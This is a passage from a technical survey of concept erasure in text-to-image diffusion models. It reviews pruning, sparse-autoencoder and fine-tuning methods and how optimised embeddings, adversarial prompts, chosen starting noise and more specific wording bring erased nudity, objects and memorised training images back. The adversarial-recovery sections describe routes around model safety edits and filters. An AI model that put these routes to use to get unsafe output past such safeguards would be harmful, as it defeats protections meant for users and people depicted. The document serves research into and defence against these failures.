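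But they hypothesized that the model would stop generating the concept, and it still generated it in 68% or 69% of these attempts. CAD's advantage over other methods suggests that it chose its parameters well, but not that the concept depended on those parameters alone. A low count on I2P is also weak evidence that a model will resist tailored attempts. In the table, CAD's count is less than half of RECE's, yet tailored attempts brought nudity back at least as often.

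Some evidence suggests that recovered concepts depend on the same neurons as before. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that adversarial prompts can reactivate neurons associated with a concept after an erasure has made them inactive, and that these neurons are more sensitive to such prompts than other neurons are. In such models, the erasure may have failed because it left the important neurons still able to function, not because the concept was spread too widely.

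That explanation doesn't work for CAD or ConceptPrune. A weight set to zero stays at zero whatever the prompt, so when nudity returned in those models, the remaining weights must have produced it. This is good evidence against strict localisation in the particular sets of weights these methods chose. A different small set might still do better, because CAD scored its parameters on only one word and used an approximation that can overlook backups.

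### Parameters that hold a concept back

Some parameters have negative CAD scores, which means that zeroing them should make a concept stronger. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 was asked for a cassette player, the classifier recognised one in only 7.2% of images. After Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the parameters with the most negative scores, the rate rose to 27.6%, while accuracy on other objects fell from 86.1% to 82.4%.

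The 7.2% figure may understate how well the model generated cassette players. In Pham and colleagues' test, even without noise, the classifier rarely ranked "cassette player" first but nearly always ranked it in the top five. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated their scores from five real photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. Part of the improvement may therefore come from generating cassette players that the classifier recognises more easily.

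In a second experiment, the researchers doubled the suppressing parameters instead of zeroing them. The share of images with a recognisable target fell to 3.5% on average across ten objects, and accuracy on other objects was 70.6%. Zeroing the promoting parameters gave almost the same result in this comparison, at 1.6% and 70.4%. Multiplying the suppressing parameters by 1.5 had no effect, and multiplying them by 3 cut accuracy on other objects to 36%. An object can thus disappear from a model's pictures while every parameter that promotes it remains in place, and someone who saw only the pictures could not tell this kind of avoidance from deletion.

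CAD also had trouble separating similar painters. Erasing Rembrandt's style could affect Caravaggio's, and vice versa. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to parameters that serve several concepts. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that even methods that edit only the part of the picture where a concept appears can weaken other concepts close to it in meaning.

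### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off is a blunt way to remove one of them. Researchers have therefore looked for cleaner units with sparse autoencoders. These are small additional networks that describe a layer's output as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a long list:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the layer's output at one location in the image, and z contains the activity of each feature. TopK keeps the few largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices so that the reconstruction, x̂, is as close to x as possible. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as horses or a cartoon style.

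Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained autoencoders on two cross-attention blocks, one for objects and one for styles. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 styles. To find a concept's features, they calculated each feature's share of the total activity on images with the concept and subtracted its share on images without it. They selected an average of 1.9 features per object, which were enough for a simple classifier to identify the object at most denoising steps. But the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than chance, so information about an object isn't confined to its top features.

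SAeUron erases a concept by multiplying the activity of that concept's features by a negative number, which goes further than switching them off because it pushes the layer's output in the opposite direction. This worked better on styles than on objects. When a style was erased, the classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of images, and still recognised other styles and the objects in about 98%. When an object was erased, the classifier failed to recognise it in 84.2% of images, and still recognised other objects in 90.1% and the requested styles in 76.8%.

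*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) later reported less encouraging results for SAeUron and a successor, SAEmnesia, which some of the same researchers had developed. An AI model used to check for flaws such as grey blobs and ghostly outlines found them in 2% of images from the unedited generator, but in about half of the images after either method had erased an object. On a set of 150 images, eighteen human annotators judged 91% of SAEmnesia's to be flawed, while the AI model flagged 40%. A classifier that can't find a horse in a grey blob counts the image as a successful erasure, so the published removal rates for these methods partly reflect damaged images.

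Cassano and colleagues attribute the flaws to the negative multipliers, which produce signals unlike those the later layers normally receive. Their alternative uses the features only to find where in the image a concept's features are active, then replaces the layer's output there with its output from elsewhere in the same image. The table compares the methods on objects, before and after an automated search for prompts that would bring the object back.

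| Method | Object recognised | Object recognised after the search | Flawed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 16.3% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron's features as detectors | 15.4% | 71.7% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 2.4% | 42.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia's features as detectors | 8.9% | 43.8% | 15.5% |

Cywiński and Deja had reported that SAeUron lost very little effectiveness under attack, but in these tests on objects it failed about two thirds of the time. Replacing the signals made the pictures much cleaner but didn't consistently make the objects harder to recover. When the researchers replaced signals only at the locations that SAeUron's features had flagged, the object remained recognisable in about half of the images, compared with about 15% when they also replaced those at neighbouring locations. Enough information about the object had evidently spread to the surrounding area for later layers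 to restore it.

SAEmnesia cut nudity detections on I2P from 743 to 47 with one feature and to 9 with two. These counts are among the lowest for any method, but 98% of the images edited with one feature were flawed. Using the same feature as a detector lowered the count to 27 and the share of flawed images to 40%. CLIP scores and FID did not reflect these flaws because researchers calculate them from ordinary captions, which rarely activate the features for nudity.

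### How many features make a concept?

The number of features that represent a concept depends on how researchers train the autoencoder, so finding a single feature doesn't show that the concept is in one place in the generator. Ordinary training can split one concept across several features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) labels the concepts during training so that each one gets a single feature, but the generator is the same in both cases. Each feature is also a direction in the layer's output, which can involve all 1,280 of the layer's neurons, so even a concept with one feature may be spread over the whole layer.

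The title *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) should be read with the same caution, because the "neuron" is a feature of an autoencoder. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To find the feature for nudity, they used 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned nudity, and looked for features that were active for one set of prompts and not the other. Removing the top feature cut nudity detections on I2P from 646 to 25, and removing twenty cut them to 17. RECE, measured in the same way, left 66. The autoencoder method's FID was 15.9, the lowest of the methods compared.

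The result is striking for such a small change to the text embedding, but He and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly on I2P prompts, so the test doesn't show how well the feature covers unfamiliar wording. The edit also leaves the denoiser unchanged, and *SAEmnesia* argues that such methods are weaker against attacks that exploit deeper parts of the model.

All these methods need the autoencoder to run while the model generates images, which slows SAeUron by about 10%. A user who downloads the model could also remove the autoencoder, just as they could remove an output filter. *PEAK* (2026) tries to avoid this by using the features to guide a permanent change to the generator's weights, while limiting how far other features can move.

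### What switching a part off can prove

If a concept disappears when researchers zero some weights, the model needed those weights to produce it from the prompts they tested, but the concept may not be stored in them. For example, Nguyen and colleagues compared four kinds of layer by repeating their object erasures and zeroing high-scoring parameters in only one kind at a time.

| Layers with zeroed parameters | Target recognised | Other objects recognised |
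|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Zeroing parameters in either the feed-forward layers or the self-attention layers removed the objects almost completely. The two sets share no parameters, so they can't both be the only place where the model stores the concept of a church. More likely, drawing a church takes a series of steps in different layers, and breaking any one of them stops it. The right-hand column also supports the claim that harmful and harmless concepts share components. Outside the feed-forward layers, the parameters that mattered for one object also mattered a great deal for the others.

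Such a result may not hold for other prompts. Most of the I2P prompts that had led to nudity stopped doing so after CAD's edit, so they depended on the zeroed parameters. The tailored attempts that still produced nudity after the edit all used triggers that worked without those parameters.

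## Memorised images: a controlled test of whether content sits in a few weights

When nudity returns after an edit, the edit may have removed the wrong weights. It is also hard to judge whether an edit has worked, because people disagree about what counts as nudity. Both problems are easier to handle with memorised training images. Given the right caption, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces certain training images almost pixel for pixel, whatever the starting noise. These images often appeared many times in the training data.

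Memorised images allow a controlled test because the target is a single picture that researchers can compare directly with the model's output. Most studies use SSCD, a network that detects copied images, and count a similarity score above 0.7 as a reproduction. A model is also very unlikely to produce a near-exact copy of one photograph by combining harmless parts, as it might with a violent scene.

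The standard set has 500 captions. For 112 of them, the model reproduces the whole image (verbatim memorisation). For the other 388, it repeats a layout or an object but varies the details (template memorisation). Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, warn that not all 500 are reliable, since some work only with particular starting noise and others match an image other than the intended one. The verbatim cases are therefore the better evidence.

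### A few neurons per image

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, traced memorised images to individual neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their three-step method, NeMo, searches the layers in the first half and the middle of the U-Net that compute cross-attention values from the text embedding.

1. It runs one denoising step from ten different starting noises. With a memorised caption, the predicted changes look alike, because the model is heading for the same picture each time.
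2. It switches off neurons that are unusually active on this caption, and keeps adding more until the predicted changes no longer look alike.
3. It switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those whose return brings the memorised image back.

With NeMo, switching off a median of four neurons stopped the model from reproducing a verbatim image, and a median of 21 did so for a template. For 28 captions, a single neuron was enough. Switching off the neurons NeMo identified cut the median similarity between the verbatim images and the model's output from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Two neurons in the first value layer, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions. Switching off as many as 750 neurons barely changed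 the quality of pictures from ordinary captions.

These neurons, like those behind a painter's name, are where the text enters the denoiser, so they may only pass it on, even though the result looks like very strong localisation. Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the U-Net reproduce the memorised images. In a few cases, mostly templates, the memorised content still appeared after NeMo switched off more than 100 neurons.

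### One set of weights for many images

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, claimed more broadly that different memorised images depend on largely the same weights. They scored the same feed-forward weights with Wanda, the pruning score behind ConceptPrune. They then zeroed the weights that ranked in the top 1% of their row and scored higher on memorised captions than on an empty prompt.

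Chavhan and colleagues chose a set of weights separately for each of ten random groups of ten captions. The sets overlapped strongly, and editing each one reduced copying on captions that had not been used to choose it. They conclude that memorisation occupies a compact part of the model. But they compared the captions with an empty prompt, not with ordinary captions, so some of the shared weights may respond to text in general.

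The researchers also tested whether someone could still extract memorised images after pruning. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on data in which 100 images appeared 50 times each, then generated many pictures per caption and looked for near-identical ones. This exposed eight memorised images before pruning and none afterwards. The test used only captions, so it couldn't show whether the pruned model would reproduce the images from some other input.

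### The images come back

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested this. The team included all five of NeMo's developers. They pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with NeMo or Wanda, then searched automatically for other text embeddings that would make the pruned model reproduce each image. These embeddings didn't have to correspond to any words. They generated ten pictures per embedding and counted an image as reproduced if at least one picture scored above 0.7.

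The table gives the results for the 112 verbatim images. It includes ESD and another fine-tuning method for concepts, Concept Ablation, which the researchers adapted to single images. The last method is their own remedy.

| Method | Reproduced from the caption | Reproduced with other embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| ESD | 11% | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 29% | 97% |
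| Fine-tuning all weights | 0% | 2% |

They found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.0, where they could identify only 32 clearly memorised images. Other embeddings brought back all of them after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

Pruning did protect against typed prompts. When Kowalczuk and colleagues restricted the search to sequences of real tokens, they found none that made the model reproduce a memorised image again. Pruning might therefore be adequate on a hosted service that accepts only text, but someone who downloads the model can bypass the text encoder and supply an embedding directly.

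### Could the embedding itself supply the image?

A text embedding in this model contains 59,136 numbers, while the latent that becomes the picture contains only 16,384, so a long enough search could produce an embedding that encodes the picture itself. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this with 100 ordinary photographs that the model had not memorised. After 1,000 search steps, they had embeddings that reproduced all 100.

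A reproduction is therefore evidence of residual knowledge only if it comes much more easily than it would for an unfamiliar image. The researchers limited the main search to 50 steps for this reason and ran the same search on images that the model hadn't memorised. The table shows the share reproduced after searches of different lengths. (Some figures differ by a point or two from the main results.)

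| Search steps | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised images, after NeMo | 79% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Memorised images, after Wanda | 18% | 49% | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Images never memorised | 0% | 0% | 2% | 8% | 25% |

Two further checks strengthen the control. The researchers searched for pictures that the model had generated from ordinary captions, to test whether a search succeeds quickly for any picture that comes naturally to the model. Those searches took about 200 steps. The researchers also limited the length of the embedding vectors. Under the tightest limit, the search still found memorised images within 50 steps, even after pruning, while unfamiliar images took 10,000.

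This is convincing evidence that the pruned models retained a great deal of information about the images, though not necessarily all of it. The search took longer after Wanda than after NeMo, so Wanda may have removed some of the information, or it may only have blocked the easiest ways to retrieve it.

### Triggers all over embedding space

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation isn't local at all. Their first argument is that the inputs that trigger a memorised image are scattered across embedding space. For one image, they started 100 searches from random points in that space. Every search found a trigger, usually near its starting point. Another 100 searches, starting from the embeddings of unrelated captions, gave the same result.

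This is strong evidence that many triggers lead to one image, but much weaker evidence about how many weights are involved. Suppose an embedding x produced the image whenever k·x exceeded some threshold, for one fixed direction k. A short move along k would then produce the image from any starting point, whatever the embedding's values in the other 59,135 directions. Triggers would exist throughout the embedding space, even though a single direction, and perhaps a single neuron, controlled the result.

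The distances between the embeddings grew, which counts against such a simple arrangement. If every search had made the same move along k, those distances would have stayed the same. The searches must have moved in different directions, though some of that movement may have made no difference to the picture.

### Different activity for the same image

The second argument concerns activity inside the model. The researchers gave the model 100 triggers for one image, always with the same starting noise, and measured how much each layer's output differed between triggers at the first denoising step. They compared this with how much the outputs differed between 100 captions for different memorised images. In the value layers, the differences were about equal. In the feed-forward layers that Wanda prunes, the outputs differed slightly less between triggers for one image, but still substantially.

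For the value layers, this adds little to the first argument. These layers just multiply the text embedding by a matrix, so widely scattered embeddings will usually give widely scattered outputs. The measure also combines all the neurons in a layer, so if the same four neurons became active every time, differences among hundreds of others could hide them.

In layers that work directly on the image, by contrast, activity varied much more between different images than between triggers for the same image, and this gap widened in deeper layers. Kowalczuk and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because different images need different signals. But the result leaves open the possibility that different triggers for an image act through one shared stage.

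There is some theoretical support for a shared stage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a small denoising network with two layers:

f(x) = W₂[W₁ᵀx]₊

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden neurons as training images, and the images point in sufficiently different directions, training has a solution in which each image occupies its own column of the weight matrices. Given image x₁, only the first neuron becomes active, and (without a penalty on large weights) the output is

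|x₁|² / (|x₁|² + σ²) · x₁

where σ is the noise level. If x₁ has length 1 and σ is 0.2, the network returns 96% of the image. Deleting one neuron would delete the image completely.

The theorem shows that such a solution exists, and other solutions can spread an image over several neurons. But Zhang and colleagues also found that in real generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, memorised images produce "spiky" activity concentrated in a few neurons, while other images produce more even activity.

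Kowalczuk and colleagues cite this result to argue that triggers are so common because an embedding only has to steer the model towards the spiky state. That is a good explanation, but it is in some tension with their claim that memorisation isn't local. If all the triggers lead to the same few active neurons, removing those neurons might work, even though NeMo and Wanda failed to identify them.

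### Inconsistent choices of weights

Their third argument is that pruning methods choose different weights depending on the trigger. For each pair of triggers for the same image, the researchers divided the number of weights chosen for both by the number chosen for either. With Wanda, this overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was above 0.8 except in the first layer, where it was about 0.6. NeMo's figures are high partly because it chose no weights in three of the seven layers, which the researchers counted as perfect agreement.

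An overlap near 0.6 isn't low in itself. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share three quarters of their members, whereas two random selections of 1% of the weights would overlap by only about 0.005. More importantly, the weights selected using different triggers for one image overlapped no more than those selected using captions for different images. The methods therefore find weights that matter to many memorised images, or to active neurons in general, rather than a set specific to one image. This also weakens Chavhan and colleagues' case, because overlap between images is good evidence of a shared store only if removing the shared weights removes the images.

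Repeating the NeMo test gives more persuasive evidence than any of these comparisons. The researchers pruned the model, searched for new triggers, pruned the neurons NeMo linked to them, and continued for five rounds. By the fourth round, pruning stopped all the triggers it targeted, yet new searches still found triggers that reproduced at least 99% of the images every time. After several rounds, NeMo sometimes couldn't find any neurons to remove, even though the trigger worked.

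This is good evidence that no small set of neurons in those value layers controls access to an image. It doesn't rule out a small set elsewhere. Activity varied in every type of layer, but the researchers tested pruning only on the parts of the model that NeMo and Wanda targeted. They acknowledge this limit and note that switching off convolutional neurons had not reduced memorisation in the original NeMo study.

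### Pruning more, or changing everything

Pruning more weights with Wanda eventually stopped the images from returning, but the model got steadily worse. The unedited model's FID was 14.4.

| Share of feed-forward weights selected for pruning | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images reproduced with other embeddings | 73% | 54% | 32% | 8% | 1% |
| FID on ordinary captions | 16.9 | 18.2 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 37.3 |

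At 10%, pictures from paraphrases of the memorised captions also deteriorated badly, because the pruned weights had also helped produce ordinary content such as people. We would expect the gradual decline if information about the images were spread over many weights. But a damaged model is harder to steer towards any picture, so we can't conclude from the 1% figure that the pruned weights had contained the images.

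Kowalczuk and colleagues' remedy changes all the model's weights. They repeatedly searched for triggers and trained the model to respond to them with pictures similar but not identical to the memorised ones, mixing in ordinary images to preserve its other abilities. This took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor for 112 images. The 50-step search then reproduced 2% of the images, compared with 39% after SISS, an earlier method for removing individual training images.

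The remedy was less effective against a longer search. With 100 steps from random starting points, 29% of the images returned, compared with 8% of unfamiliar images in the earlier control. When the model was trained against triggers from longer searches, 5% returned. This kind of test can't demonstrate much more protection than that, because an even longer search can reproduce any image.

FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, but other measures showed some loss of quality. Two models trained to predict human preferences ranked pictures from five versions of the generator, with 1 as the best rank. The unedited model averaged 2.6 and 2.5, while the fine-tuned model averaged 3.2 and 3.1. Further training on ordinary images improved both of the fine-tuned model's averages to 2.7, and only 3% of the memorised images returned.

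The researchers also tried a small adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a limited change to each layer it covers. It failed to remove the images even after 50 passes through the training data, ten times as many as the full method needed. They take this as further evidence that memorisation is spread across the model. However, the adapter covered all the fully connected layers and, in one version, the convolutional layers too. It limited the rank of each change to 128, so the change to a layer's output could depend on at most 128 directions in its input. Its failure therefore suggests that removing the images takes a more complicated change than the adapter allowed, but doesn't show that the change must involve many layers. Fully retraining only a few layers would be a better test of whether it must.

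### From one image to a whole concept

All of this evidence comes from older models, mostly Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only one with a large public set of known memorised captions. Some of the effect depends on that model's design. When Kim and No replaced the vectors for a caption's words with zeros, the picture had a similarity of 0.42 to the original output. When they kept only the words' vectors, the similarity was 0.04. They attribute this to the repeated end-of-text tokens that fill the unused positions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 fills those positions differently, and exact copying largely disappears. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, found that other tokens can also attract unusually strong attention, and that these vary by caption. Kim and No note that nobody has systematically studied memorisation in Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux.

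Kowalczuk and colleagues also stress that removing an image is a different task from removing a concept. A model should still be able to draw cars after losing a memorised photograph of one, but not after the concept is erased. ESD's developers designed it to erase concepts, so its failure in these tests is weak evidence of how well it does that.

Pruning probably fails for harmful concepts too. If Zhang and colleagues are right that memorised images concentrate activity in a few neurons and other content doesn't, a memorised image should be easier to localise than nudity or violence. Yet two pruning methods that appeared to find the right weights left most of the images recoverable. A concept also has far more acceptable outputs than a single photograph, so a search to recover it has many more ways to succeed.

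The success of fine-tuning is less likely to carry over to harmful concepts such as nudity. The model can stop reproducing one photograph and still draw everything in it, and the researchers could train it on similar pictures that it was still allowed to produce. Someone erasing nudity has to stop the model from producing all the similar pictures as well, while preserving the harmless images of people that depend on some of the same weights.

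## Tests for knowledge that remains after erasure

A concept such as "church" has no single original to compare with a model's output, as a memorised photograph does. Testers must check whether an edited model still draws churches in response to any kind of input, and different kinds can give different results. Lu and colleagues therefore ran several tests, which they call probes, on the same edited models. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, for 13 objects and painters' styles, and generated more than 100,000 images.

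### Steering away or destroying

Lu and colleagues' distinction between avoidance and destruction is easiest to see in terms of probability. For a prompt c and an image x, Bayes' rule gives

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

How likely a model is to draw an image for a given prompt depends on how likely it is to draw that image without any prompt and how strongly it associates the image with the prompt. An avoidance edit weakens the association, so the word "church" no longer produces churches, but the model is as likely as before to draw them when something else steers it towards them. A destruction edit makes the model less likely to draw the image even without a prompt, so changing the prompt is much less effective at recovering it.

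The two kinds of edit should also differ in what the model draws in place of the erased concept. After destruction, the word still guides the model towards churches, so the model should consistently draw the closest thing it still can. After avoidance, the word gives little guidance, so the replacements should vary. Gradient ascent and task vectors, which both train much of the denoiser, tended to produce one consistent replacement, while both versions of ESD produced varied ones. Lu and colleagues warn that this test can mislead, since an avoidance edit can also redirect a word to one fixed alternative.

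Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the target. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target more readily, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. The other methods were UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u and STEREO. STEREO trains the model against inputs that bring the concept back.

### Seven methods under the same probes

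The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. The second column gives results after an automated search for an embedding that would make the edited model draw the object, and the third after a search for a prompt that would do the same. In the next two, the unedited model ran the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last column gives accuracy on objects that were not erased.

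| Method | Object named | Optimised embedding | Optimised prompt | Finished from step 5 | Finished from step 10 | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
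| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven erasure methods look successful on prompts that name the object, but they differ when tested with an optimised embedding. The embedding brought the object back in 71.2% of images after UCE, close to the unedited model's 78% from an ordinary prompt, but in only 0.6% after gradient ascent.

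Long searches put unfamiliar photographs into the embedding itself, but this search is much less likely to have done so with the object. It learned a single vector of 768 numbers for one new word from 100 pictures, and that vector had to work with fresh starting noise. A vector of that size has little room for the details of even one picture. The same search also failed almost completely after gradient ascent, which it wouldn't have done if the embedding could supply the object by itself.

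Gradient ascent left the model worse at drawing other objects than UCE did, with accuracy of 52.2% compared with 75.0%. This general damage can't explain the whole difference on the target, because reducing UCE's 71.2% in the same proportion gives about 50%, which is still far above gradient ascent's 0.6%. Gradient ascent therefore seems to have removed most of the model's ability to draw the target. Lu and colleagues kept the training short, at 60 steps for most concepts and ten for two of them, and longer training might have done more damage to the rest of the model's drawing ability.

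### Passing one probe and failing another

A model edited with STEREO never drew the erased object when the prompt named it, and the optimised embedding recovered the object in only 6.3% of images. Lu and colleagues found a weakness when the edited model finished pictures that the unedited model had started. The object appeared in 3.2% of images when the unedited model ran the first five steps, and in 21.2% when it ran the first ten. Similarly, a model edited with RECE drew the object in 7.2% of images from optimised prompts and 36.5% of those started by the unedited model.

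The latent already contains some of the object when the edited model starts from it, because rough shapes form early in generation. The edited model must still contribute something, since a model erased with gradient ascent produced a recognisable object from the same starting latents in only 3.2% of cases at step ten. But gradient ascent may push the image away from the target. A model trained without images of churches would be a better comparison, because it would show how much of a church a model can complete from a partly formed image without having learned the concept.

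Lu and colleagues also masked the middle of a picture and had the model fill it in. The classifier's results are of little use here because it scored the whole picture, and the mask covered less than a fifth of it. Even after gradient ascent, the classifier recognised the object in 61.7% of images. The CLIP score for the filled area alone is more informative, at 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector method and 22.7 for STEREO. The task vector model could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*, despite its strong results against optimised embeddings. But a model can continue brushstrokes from the surrounding canvas even if it retains nothing about Van Gogh, so this test gives weaker evidence of remaining knowledge for styles than for objects.

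The simplest probe adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so the image can depart from the path set by the edit. The object returned in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, but in only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. Each case was the best of 24 attempts, as judged by CLIP, which inflates the rates. With a 4.4% chance per image, 24 independent attempts would include at least one success 66% of the time even if the noise did nothing. More worryingly, samplers with an ordinary amount of randomness already produced the object in 13% to 21% of cases for ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE. A user could choose such a sampler without intending to recover an erased concept.

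In the published version, Lu and colleagues add a probe that uses a small classifier to steer each half-finished latent towards the concept. This probe found traces of the concept in models where other probes had failed. Some of those traces may come from the classifier, since it has learned what the concept looks like. The researchers conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The results for UCE, RECE and ESD fit that conclusion well, but the evidence for the other three methods is more mixed.

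### Narrower words and added details

An erased concept can also return without any automated search, when a prompt uses a more specific word or adds a detail. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE to measure this. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and food. Each object has one plain prompt and 63 that add a size, colour, material or some combination of these, as in "a small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056 prompts. The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four images per prompt.

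The unedited model drew the target and its variants in 92.7% of images. After erasure, the rate ranged from 23.1% for RECE to 34.4% for SPM, a method that adds small adapters to the model. The further a prompt was from the erased phrase, the more often the target returned. For example, all the methods removed "bird", but the edited models still drew a red bird.

Erasing a whole class by its name did little to stop models from generating its members. After "vehicle" was erased, 92% to 95% of images from prompts for particular vehicles still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 classes, every method left the rate above 80%. Kitchen items and indoor objects had the lowest rates, at 57% to 66%.

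Counting a bicycle as a failure is reasonable even when the maker erased only the word "vehicle", because someone who erases "violence" wants to block the many violent scenes that prompts can describe without that word. The results also match the algebra of closed-form edits, which move another phrase only as far as it overlaps with the erased one. They are strong evidence, obtained with plain English prompts, that many triggers lead to one concept.

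The methods damaged harmless concepts too. Before erasure, the model drew the objects it was supposed to keep 92.2% of the time; afterward, it did so between 53.3% and 66.9% of the time. Concepts close to the target suffered most. Whichever method was used to erase "blue couch", the edited model could not produce a blue chair. Erasure also made attributes more likely to move to the wrong object. When a prompt gave the erased object an attribute and mentioned a second object without one, the second object took on the attribute in 52% to 61% of images, up from 35% before the edit. With "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird.

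Saha and colleagues also tried erasing every variant of an object, and found that erasing them one at a time removed the target much more effectively than erasing them all at once. One possible reason is that the edits overlap. Erasing "red couch" also affects "couch", so a long series of edits repeatedly pushes the plain word away from its original meaning, while a single calculation has to balance all the variants. The comparison measures only how often the target survives, so the extra edits could also do a lot of unmeasured damage to harmless pictures.

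### Inputs other than prompts

People who edit pictures or personalise a generator often supply learned embeddings or specially chosen starting noise. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether these inputs bypass erasure. They erased ten kinds of object and animal from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains small added modules against adversarial prompts. They then used an object detector to check whether the target appeared.

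One input was an embedding learned from pictures of the target. Another was the starting noise from which the model would reproduce a given picture, estimated by running the denoising process backwards. The researchers obtained both inputs from the edited model. They also obtained them from the original model, to imitate someone without access to the edited model's weights. The table shows how often the target appeared.

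| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the target | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Noise from the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

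The unedited model drew the target in 96.1% of images when the prompt named it. Receler's training protects it against adversarial prompts but gives it almost no protection against chosen starting noise. Noise from the edited model brought the erased target back more than half the time, even when the prompt named the target, which should have triggered the erasure.

Weng and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which uses attention maps partway through generation to find where the target is forming and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. This cut the rates in the last row to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Like an output filter, the remedy is extra code that anyone who downloads the model can leave out.

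The results with starting noise look the most damning in the table. In similar tests, Rusanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found many different starting latents that made an edited model draw each picture of an erased concept. They suggested that full erasure may be intractable.

Recovering a picture of the target with this kind of test doesn't prove that the model knows the concept. The researcher starts with such a picture, and the noise is as large as the latent, so it can encode the picture's content. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the backward process on an untrained network with random weights, and it still returned an image that looked like the target.

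Xiang and colleagues looked for a way to recognise such false positives. When noise is added to a clean latent z₀ in the usual way, the expected squared length of the result at step t is

ᾱ_t · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · D

where ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the picture, and D is the number of values in the latent. The squared length should therefore rise towards D. In the trained model it roughly did, but in the random network it fell. The researchers added a penalty for paths that drop far below the expected value. With this penalty in place, their test still recovered erased concepts in experiments covering twelve erasure methods, using an empty prompt throughout.

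That is much better evidence of residual knowledge than reconstruction alone, but a random network is a weak control. A model trained on everything except churches would still learn to draw walls, roofs and towers, and might reconstruct a particular church from well-chosen noise along a normal path. Unless a test can distinguish such a model from an edited one, it can't separate knowledge of churches from a general ability to draw buildings.

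### Erased concepts that return after harmless training

Further training can test whether a model kept an erased concept without teaching it again, as long as the new pictures have nothing to do with that concept. A few photographs of a dog contain no information about guns, so if a model starts drawing guns again after training on the dog photographs, it must have kept the ability.

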